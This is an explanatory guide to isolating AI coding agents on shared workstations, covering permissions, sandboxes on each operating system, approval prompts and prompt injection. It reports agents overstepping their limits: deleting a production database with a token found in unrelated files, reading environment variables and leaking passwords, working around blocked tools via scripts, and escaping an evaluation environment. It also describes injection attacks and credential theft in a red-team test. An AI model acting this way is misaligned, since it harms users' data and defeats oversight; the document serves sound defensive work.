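# Isolating AI agents from sensitive resources on shared workstations

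## What an agent on a workstation can reach

An AI agent is software that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out on a computer. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps the company's coding agent might take: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. All six steps concern one folder of source code. But the agent runs under the programmer's account and, subject to any approval prompts, can run any command the programmer could. Most of what those commands can open, such as private letters, saved logins, and the key to the company's servers, has nothing to do with the test.

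Isolation means narrowing this reach to something nearer what the task needs. It matters most on a shared workstation, a computer that an agent and at least one person both use and that holds the person's data and accounts. Many people seem to work without it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox, where controls outside a program limit its access to files, devices and the network. The survey was informal and drew on the author's professional contacts and fellow students, so the figure is only a rough indication.

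### Processes, accounts and the kernel

When somebody starts a program, the operating system creates a process, which is a running copy of that program with its own memory. Every process carries the identity of a user account, normally that of the person who started it, and any process it starts inherits that identity. To read the disk or use the network, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. When a process makes a system call to open a file, the kernel checks the process's identity against the file's permissions and then opens the file or refuses.

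The kernel does not consider the purpose of a request when it checks file permissions, so it treats a text editor, a test program and an agent alike if they all run from one account. Permissions that keep colleagues from reading a private key therefore let all three of its owner's programs read it. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) conclude in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including access to secrets and login credentials. There are exceptions, such as macOS asking for consent before a program opens certain personal folders or records the screen. But a user who gives that consent to the terminal, the window for typing commands, generally gives it to every command started there, including the agent.

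This arrangement neglects the principle of least privilege, which holds that every user or program should have only the permissions necessary for its function. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) dates the principle's formal statement to the 1970s. Organizations mostly settled for assigning permissions by job role, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this obstacle does not apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out a set of permissions when the task is assigned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for permissions that follow the current task. It also calls on those who deploy agents to keep them from running with excessive access to the host (the workstation's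 own operating system and everything outside the agent's isolated environment).

For the failing test, least privilege would mean access to only one folder, the test program and the model. But the test may fail because a library is missing, and then the agent also needs access to a server to download it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats this as the central dilemma: a useful agent needs authority that can change from one task to the next, but a broad grant gives it excess authority that anyone who misdirects it can exploit.

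### Sensitive host resources

A sensitive host resource is anything on the workstation that the agent's task does not require and that would cause harm if exposed or changed. The table shows how a program running under a person's account usually reaches each kind of resource. Details differ between operating systems, and the right-hand column lists only the common obstacles.

| Resource | How a program reaches it | What may stand in the way |
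|---|---|---|
| Key files, such as server login keys and cloud credentials | It opens them by name, like any other file in the home folder. | A passphrase on the key, if the owner set one |
| Environment variables, the named settings that a process receives when it starts | It inherits them from the process that started it, and can often read those of the account's other processes. | A starting program that removes secrets first |
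| Keychains, the operating system's encrypted password stores | It asks the store, which normally stays unlocked while the person is logged in. | A consent prompt for each program, on macOS |
| Browser sessions | It copies the cookies that keep the person logged in to websites, or operates the open browser. | Encryption of the cookie file |
| Clipboard | It asks the desktop for whatever the person last copied. | Limits on background programs, on some desktops |
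| Screen | It asks the desktop for a screenshot. | A consent prompt, on macOS and some Linux desktops |
| Input devices | It sends artificial keystrokes and clicks to other windows, or records real ones. | Consent on macOS; Windows shields administrators' windows |
| Local network services | It connects to a database or control panel on the same machine, or to a device on the same network. | A password, which local services often lack |
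| Other users' files | It opens those whose permissions admit everybody, or uses administrator rights if the account has them. | Ordinary file permissions |

Environment variables are easy to overlook because an agent can read them without opening a file. Developers often use them to pass passwords and service keys to programs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes commands that receive cloud and model-provider keys only because the software around the model did not remove the keys before starting the commands. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that this leak requires no flaw in any program, since every command run through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, receives the credentials by default. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that a coding assistant could not find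 its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the PC's environment variables instead, and leaked working passwords.

Access to files can do even more damage, because a small file may contain a credential that controls a large remote system. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It searched unrelated files, found an API token (a string that authorizes a program to use an online service) and deleted the database and its attached backups with a single command. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the token was meant only for adding and removing web domains. By his account, reported in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the hosting provider had given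 the token full permissions, including deletion, without a warning.

In that case, the agent could read files that its task did not need, and the token could do more than its owner believed. Limiting the agent's file access would have fixed the first problem even though nobody had noticed the second. People rarely know exactly what each credential on their machine permits, which is a fair part of the argument for isolation. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example in which a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of token that is not limited to particular repositories. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user.

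On a shared machine, an agent can also reach other users' data. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warned that some software for connecting agents to services kept credentials in files that every account on the computer could read, so one person's agent might read another person's keys. Giving the agent a separate account does not by itself prevent this. Microsoft has been testing such accounts in Windows, and its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) notes that they can still open any folder that is open to all authenticated users.

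### The parts of a coding agent

"The agent" is really several programs, and they do not all run in the same place. The language model does the choosing. Around it sits a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages the text it receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model over the network.
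2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a certain command.
3. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

With commercial services, the model runs on the provider's servers, while the harness and the commands run on the workstation in the user's account. When the agent reads a file, the harness sends the contents to the provider in the next request, unless the user has configured it to use a local model. The contents may also be saved on the workstation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores every message, tool use and result as unencrypted text in the user's home folder, so a password that the agent printed once could still be there after the task ends.

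An agent can reach the same files through built-in file tools or shell commands, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The file tools read and edit files from inside the harness's own process. Shell commands run as new processes and can do much more. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an unrestricted command can read secrets, use the network, rewrite a project's history or install software, all with the user's privileges. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start but has no effect on the built-in tool for reading files, and calls this the most commonly misunderstood point about the product.

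An agent can also get tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The server may run on somebody else's computer or locally on the workstation. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server may have direct access to the user's system and that other processes on the machine may be able to reach it. The harness often starts the local server itself, in which case the protocol's maintainers expect both to run with much the same privileges. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that MCP servers have to provide their own safeguards. Confining the agent's shell commands may therefore leave a local MCP server unconfined.

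### Prompt injection

The agents in the cases above went wrong on their own, but other people can also steer agents through prompt injection. They plant instructions in material given to an agent, and the agent follows them against its user's interests. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as parts of one text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) states that agents cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from planted ones. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

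Even the failing test gives an attacker several ways to get text to the agent. The agent may read the project's README, which any contributor can edit. It may automatically load an agent instruction file included with the project. The test program's output also goes to the model, and a tampered test program can print anything.

A misdirected agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone without its authority induces to misuse that authority. Norm Hardy described the pattern in 1988, in a program that "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. When a misdirected agent opens a key file, the kernel grants the request because it comes from an account with permission to open the file.

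Training helps a good deal against prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5% to 6%, which is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Training does little when the user unknowingly passes on the malicious instruction. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to distrust it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft, by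 blocking access to the credentials file and connections to the outside address.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The simplest way to try to keep the agent out of the folder that holds those cloud credentials is to write "do not read this folder" in the prompt or in a standing instruction file. The model receives this instruction as more text, which makes a forbidden read less likely but doesn't block it. Anthropic describes its own instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration, and Pirch and colleagues observe that later text can override security guidance of this kind. Vyskočil and colleagues report from experience that agents sometimes disobey an explicit instruction, apologize, and soon disobey it again.

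A firmer method is a rule in the harness, which checks each tool call before carrying it out. Ordinary program code makes the decision, so the model cannot change it. But the harness mostly judges a command by its wording. Anthropic states that a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. Agents do find such workarounds, with or without bad intent. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were unable to use the version-control program git and reached its functions through a Python script. The harness may also be exposed to the input it is supposed to police. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming material.

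The kernel can enforce the same rule at the system call. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, so the rule applies equally to a familiar command, a script or the test program, whatever the model was trying to achieve. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* makes a similar point about credentials, that an agent cannot misuse one that its environment never contained, however capable the agent becomes. This seems right, provided that the configuration is correct and the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Neither measure prevents an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, such as a valid login to a remote service. This is one reason to use credential proxies, programs that hold the secret outside the sandbox and add it only to approved requests.

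A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, called the guest, and therefore its own kernel. A process inside it makes system calls to the guest's kernel instead of the host's, and can open only files that the guest contains or that somebody has shared with it. Prasakis explains that to reach anything else on the host, an attacker would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine.

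All of these limits depend on the enforcing software being genuine, which cryptographic hashes and digital signatures help check. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so comparing hashes reveals whether a file has changed. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute it from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't guarantee how the program will behave, since a correctly signed agent can still follow an instruction that somebody planted in a README.

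## Deciding what to protect and how strong a boundary to use

Before choosing a sandbox, someone has to decide what the agent needs, what it must not reach, and which failures to guard against. These decisions form a threat model, which differs a lot between users. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) argues that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on someone's own machine, while a laboratory that tests agents' hacking skills needs a whole system of controls.

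### An example machine

Take an invented workstation in the office of a small online shop. Ines, a programmer, and Karl, the bookkeeper, both use it, each with their own account. Ines runs a coding agent under her account and asks it to fix a failing test. Her account can reach:

- a repository, which is the folder holding the shop's source code and the history of its changes
- an SSH key, a file that lets her log in to the shop's server and upload code to a hosting site without typing a password
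- a cloud credentials file, which is enough to create or delete the shop's databases
- a browser session, logged in to her email and the company's bank
- the clipboard, which sometimes holds a password she has just copied

Karl's home folder contains payroll records. He once made one of his folders readable to everyone on the machine so Ines could print from it, then forgot about it. So the agent can read that folder too.

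### Which failures to plan for

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A user might run a destructive command they don't understand, tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys them, or paste in a colleague's prompt without reading all of it.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, such as using a credential it happens to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error and began searching environment variables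 and configuration files for other tokens. In another, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote repository. Better models will not necessarily reduce this risk. Anthropic observes that they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to rule out.

Outside attackers can use prompt injection, or they can attack the software around the model in the ordinary way.

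The cause of an agent's harmful behavior makes little difference to the design of a boundary. Prasakis's threat model for SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. This assumption is pessimistic but convenient, because the same limits then protect against all three sources of risk.

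What does matter is the direction of the harm. Prasakis separates two:

- **From the sandbox to the host.** The agent might install malware or delete and edit files. Limits in this direction protect the workstation.
- **From the sandbox to the network.** The agent might send out data that it holds, or attack other machines. Limits in this direction protect the data inside the sandbox and everybody outside it.

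File limits should keep the agent on the example machine from reading the SSH key, but they can't keep it from sending the shop's source code to a stranger, because it needs to read that code to do its work. Preventing that requires network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that each limit also depends on the other. Without network limits, a misdirected agent could send out any secret it managed to read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files and so regain network access.

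### Needed, forbidden and approval-only access

With these failures in mind, Ines can sort what her account can reach into three groups.

| Resource or action | Agent's access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in the repository | Needed: read and change | Fixing the test means editing code. |
| Test program and programming tools | Needed: read and run | The agent has to use the tools but not alter them. |
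| Model provider's server | Needed: connect | The harness has to reach the model. |
| New library from a public package registry | Approval only | The test may require it, but strangers wrote it. |
| Upload to the code-hosting site | Approval only | It affects colleagues and is hard to take back. |
| Project settings that start programs | Approval only | A changed setting could later run a command outside the sandbox. |
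| SSH key | Forbidden | It opens the shop's server. |
| Cloud credentials file | Forbidden | It controls the databases. |
| Browser session | Forbidden | It gives access to email and the bank. |
| Clipboard | Forbidden | It may hold a password; Ines can paste text to the agent herself. |
| Karl's files | Forbidden | Ines cannot consent on Karl's behalf. |
| Administrator rights | Forbidden | They would override most of the other entries. |

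The SSH key is forbidden even though uploads require it. If a credential proxy holds the key, Ines can approve an upload without giving the agent the key. Karl's files are forbidden rather than available on approval because the approval prompt would go to Ines, not Karl.

Practitioners set similar limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who reached the permission questions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it root access (unlimited administrator rights). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, although 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. Several interviewees also judged a request by whether it fitted the task, so they could accept a permission for one task and find it suspicious for another.

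In that survey, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access. I would check what a folder contains before granting even read-only access, because an agent can steal a key just by reading it.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even a read-only code folder can expose credentials, because developers leave database passwords, service keys and registry tokens in settings files next to the code. Ines should therefore check the repository for secrets before she shares it.

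### How much approval prompts catch

An approval-only entry works only if somebody reads the prompt. The evidence on this is discouraging, though much of it comes from Anthropic reporting on its own product.

Anthropic's usage data first showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure measures how often users approved something they should have rejected. Most prompts were probably for harmless commands, which a careful user would also approve. Anthropic also points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. That difference is consistent with users paying too little attention to permission requests, but they may also have more opinions about plans.

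Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ines would, and people guarding their own files might refuse somewhat more often.

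Independent research supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61%. Respondents were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% often let agents read even those without close review. Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The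 data are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to be representative.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the boundary could run without approval. That figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Another remedy is to let a second model do the approving. Claude Code's auto mode allows routine actions, such as reading files, and passes riskier ones to a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Two figures describe how well the approver did in the company's early tests:

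- **It caught about 83% of overeager actions.** The test set contained 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The approver therefore missed about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.
- **It blocked about 0.4% of benign commands.** This comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from other people's.

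In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did.

Test results for auto mode depend heavily on the choice of cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested it independently. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization. The tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so this figure does not predict the rate in everyday work. But a shared workstation also holds permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such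 as Ines's files and Karl's.

Since August 2026, Claude Code has started new sessions in auto mode by default on several of its plans, so many users now see few approval prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that auto mode's approver is a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. A command it wrongly allows can reach whatever the environment leaves open.

### Five kinds of boundary

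Boundaries differ mainly in how much the agent's environment still shares with the host. The table shows the usual case for each, but a careless configuration can weaken any of them.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and usually the account and desktop | Low, with little slowdown | Files the rules leave readable; tools that run outside it; kernel flaws |
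| Separate account | Kernel, installed programs and hardware | Low to medium; the accounts have to exchange files | Files open to all users; local network services; kernel flaws |
| Container | Kernel | Medium; somebody has to build and maintain the environment | Shared folders; kernel flaws |
| Virtual machine | Hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | Medium to high; extra memory and set-up | Shared folders; flaws in that software |
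| Separate computer | Often the local network and online accounts | High; a second machine to buy and maintain | Anything people copy to it or log in to on it; other devices on the network |

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let the agent's code escape the container. Process sandboxes and separate accounts share this weakness, but a virtual machine does not, because it has its own kernel.

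Anthropic's deployment guide rates its process sandbox "good", containers as dependent on their set-up, and virtual machines "excellent" if configured correctly. These ratings are the company's judgements, not measurements. The guide also covers gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself so that they don't reach the host's kernel. Pure calculation runs at nearly full speed under gVisor, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could be a problem for a large set of tests. Virtual machines can start faster and use less memory than their reputation suggests. Firecracker, which runs microVMs (small virtual machines made to start quickly), can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The time people spend setting up the guest system is often a bigger drawback.

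The table gives only a rough ranking. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but finds the comparison much harder for Seatbelt, the process sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the threat model. Configuration can matter more than the type of boundary. If Ines shares her whole home folder with a virtual machine, the agent inside can read her SSH key, while a modest process sandbox that hides the key would protect it. In Anthropic's products, established sandboxing software held up while the company's own additions failed, which is a reason to prefer mature components over homemade ones.

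Every boundary leaves some exposure. An agent that can write to the repository can damage it, and an agent with a network connection can leak what it has read to any destination it is allowed to contact. Boundaries can also fail, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 left the environment the company had meant to keep them in.

### Why many people use no sandbox

Prasakis's survey suggests that cost is only part of the explanation. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

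The 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and 9 thought it was not worth the effort. Only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult.

Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 disliked having to recreate their tools, settings and logins, 8 had difficulty with network connections, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

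The sample is small, and a third of the agent users in it worked in security, so Prasakis expects adoption in the wider population to be well below 38.2%. However, the figure may leave out some sandbox users, because 7 of the people who had "never used" a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Wu and colleagues found that 53% of their respondents restricted their agents' access in some way, which is a much broader category than sandboxing.

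### Matching the boundary to the user

Anthropic argues that the strength of the isolation should depend on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and knows which ones delete files, so Anthropic gave that product a process sandbox whose limits the user can override by approving an exception. Most users of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, cannot read such commands, so their approval would not be a meaningful check. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork's commands in a virtual machine and recommends a fixed boundary for such users. It considers a mismatch in either direction a failure, because too strict a boundary slows experts needlessly and too flexible a one makes other users responsible for decisions they can't make.

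The argument is partly right, but a user who can judge a command may still approve it without looking. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed could presumably have understood the actions they approved without checking. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Expertise justifies leaving a few exceptions to the user, but it is a weak reason to depend on dozens of prompts a day.

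On the example machine, Ines could reasonably use a process sandbox while she works on the shop's own code. The sandbox would have to cover the whole harness, including its file tools and MCP servers, and block the desktop connection that programs use to read the clipboard. She would then get three kinds of approval request, all of which she can judge. If she starts running code from strangers, an attack on the kernel becomes more plausible and a virtual machine is easier to justify.

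If Karl wants an agent to sort invoices, he needs a boundary that doesn't require him to review shell commands, such as a virtual machine with a copy of the invoices and none of his other files. Whatever Ines chooses for herself, Karl should also restrict access to the folder he left open, because her sandbox protects his payroll records only as long as she configures it correctly.

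## Restricting the agent's processes

The lightest boundary available to Ines is a process sandbox, in which the host's kernel restricts one program and every process it starts. The agent still works in her real project folder with her real tools, but the kernel blocks some requests that her account's permissions would normally allow.

### One command, from the agent to the kernel

Suppose the agent wants to run the shop's tests. In a typical design, the command goes through these steps:

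1. The model returns a tool call containing the command.
2. The harness looks up the policy in its settings, which list the folders the command may read or change and the network access it may have.
3. The harness translates the policy into a form that the operating system accepts and starts a small launcher program.
4. The launcher creates a process, puts the limits on it, and only then lets it run the command.
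5. The test program makes a system call to open a file. The kernel checks both Ines's ordinary permissions and the sandbox's rules, and opens the file only if both allow it.
6. The test program starts other programs, which inherit the limits.

The harness therefore sets the policy and the kernel enforces it. The settings file is worth protecting because a command that can change it can loosen the limits on later commands. Anthropic warns of this risk for people who turn off Claude Code's file limits and keep only its network limits.

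The limits in step 4 also need to be in place before the command starts, because otherwise it would briefly have Ines's full access. On Windows, Microsoft's sandboxing software avoids this by creating the process in a suspended state, attaching the limits, and then letting it run (Holmwood, *MXC Internals*, 2026).

Programs started by a sandboxed agent inherit its restrictions, which makes the sandbox hard to avoid indirectly. OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that when Codex starts git, a package manager or a test runner, that program gets the same limits. But a program that was already running outside the sandbox uses its own permissions, even when it acts on a request from a sandboxed command. For example, Docker, a popular tool for running containers, has a background service that accepts requests through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that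 giving a sandboxed command access to this socket effectively gives it access to the host.

### Linux: bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Linux has no single sandbox. Developers combine several kernel features, each of which covers part of the problem.

**Bubblewrap** launches a command in its own namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree, the network connections or the list of running processes. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree and adds only the folders that the policy names, as either read-only or writable. If the folder with Ines's SSH key is left out, it doesn't appear in the command's file tree. Bubblewrap can also give the command a private network with no route to the outside.

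Bubblewrap cannot allow some websites and block others, so a harness that filters by site must add a proxy outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap also depends on the system letting ordinary users create namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks this by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI tell users to load a rule that exempts bubblewrap. OpenAI prefers this to lifting the restriction for every program on the machine.

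**Landlock** lets a process give up some of its own access. The process lists the folders it will still need, and the kernel blocks it and its descendants from all others. This requires neither administrator rights nor a private file tree. Wang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Sandlock* that Landlock began with files, then added rules for TCP ports (TCP carries most web traffic), and by Linux 6.12 could also limit signals and some local sockets. An older kernel may therefore enforce only part of a policy. Landlock can restrict a command to a port but not to a particular server, and it does not cover UDP, another common network protocol.

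**Seccomp** filters the system calls a program makes. It can block a whole type of call, such as those that mount or unmount disks, which keeps the program away from parts of the kernel it doesn't need. But it can't distinguish Ines's SSH key from her source code, because opening either file uses the same system call, and the file's name is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. Sandboxes therefore combine seccomp with a mechanism that controls file access. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, including the one Docker uses.

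Many Windows users run Linux tools in WSL2, a Linux virtual machine built into Windows. When a command inside WSL2 starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket. According to Anthropic, a command in the Linux version of Claude Code's sandbox can therefore start Windows programs if the optional filter is missing.

### macOS: Seatbelt

To use Seatbelt, the harness writes a profile that lists which operations to allow or deny, then starts the command through a launcher that applies the profile. Codex generates a profile to match the user's chosen mode and adds system locations that common tools need. A profile can cover more than files. For example, GitHub Copilot uses one to block sandboxed commands from accessing the macOS keychain by default.

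Seatbelt has an advantage over bubblewrap because it checks its rules each time a program tries to do something. Anthropic's sandboxing software blocks changes to certain risky files, such as git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. On macOS, where the software uses Seatbelt, this protection includes repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, where it uses bubblewrap, the software lists the protected files once, before the command starts, so it misses a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends reviewing anything an unattended Linux session created.

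Codex has a similar limitation with rules that use patterns. Ines might forbid Codex from reading any file whose name ends in ".env", because developers often keep passwords in such files. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on Linux and Windows may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep it looks. The rule could miss a file that is deeper than that or created after the search.

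Seatbelt's weak point is controlling network access. Microsoft's software cannot use it to allow or block particular websites or addresses. Anthropic gets around this by sending traffic through a proxy.

### Windows: AppContainer and the alternatives

On Windows, each file has a list of the identities that may read or change it. AppContainer, the process sandbox built into Windows, gives a program an additional identity that starts with almost no access. The developer then grants what the program needs, such as access to the internet or a particular folder.

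AppContainer suits an app whose needs its developer knows in advance. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI rejected it because a coding agent may need a shell, git, Python, package managers and any number of other programs. OpenAI also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs to work directly with the user's files and tools, and Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox.

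A third candidate was integrity levels, which Windows uses to stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. Codex could have run at a low level, with only the project folder marked as low. But then every other program running at a low level on the machine could also have changed the project.

OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. Its first version created an artificial identity for Codex and gave it permission to change the project folder. Windows then allowed a change only if both the user and this identity had permission. This worked well for files, but the network limits were only settings that pointed common tools at a dead address. A program could ignore them and connect directly, and Windows could not apply a firewall rule to the artificial identity to prevent this.

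The current version therefore runs commands under two new local accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator rights once, during set-up. OpenAI still offers the older version, with its weaker network limits, for people who cannot get those rights.

Windows normally stops one user from reading another's personal folder, but OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever its user could, so the set-up program gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's folder. If Ines used Codex on Windows, the default settings would let a command read her SSH key, though the firewall could stop the command from sending it out.

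### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2. It is off by default and does not support native Windows, where commands run unsandboxed.

When the sandbox is on, shell commands can change files in the project folder and a temporary folder. They can read much more by default. In May 2026, Anthropic described the default as access to the entire computer except for certain denied folders. Ines therefore also needs to restrict reading. She can forbid it anywhere in her home folder and then make an exception for the project. Newer versions have a single setting for much the same purpose.

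That still leaves everything that isn't a shell command. Anthropic lists what runs outside the sandbox:

- the built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web
- hooks, which are commands that the user has set Claude Code to run automatically at certain moments
- local MCP servers
- monitors that come with plugins, and language servers, which analyze code for errors
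- small helper commands, such as one that fetches the key for the model provider

The built-in tools follow Claude Code's own permission rules instead, so Ines has to protect her SSH key in those rules as well. The hooks, MCP servers and helpers run with her full access. The MCP server's access may be the most serious gap on the list, because someone else usually wrote the server.

Shell commands can also get outside the sandbox. When one fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. In the ordinary manual mode, Ines sees a prompt for this unless she has already created a rule that allows the command, in which case the rule also approves the retry. If she once told Claude Code always to allow her test command, she has also allowed that command to run outside the sandbox, probably without realizing it.

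The user can turn retries off. Before version 2.1.285, a settings file in the repository, which a stranger may have written, could turn them back on. Anthropic has since changed the software so that the user's choice to turn them off takes priority.

Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, and may have to for tools such as Docker that do not work inside it. This is riskier than it looks when the excluded tool reads its instructions from a file in the project, because the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the tool outside it. Anthropic advises keeping such exceptions narrow and granting access to one more folder or website instead where that is enough.

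Finally, if the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A separate setting makes the program exit instead. Ines should use that setting, since it would be hard to notice that the sandbox had stopped working after a system update.

### Wrapping the whole agent

Ines can close most of these gaps by running Claude Code itself inside a sandbox. Anthropic publishes the software behind Claude Code's built-in sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to any program. If Ines starts Claude Code through the runtime, the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers all inherit the limits because they run in the restricted process or its descendants. The package is still a research preview, so its settings may change.

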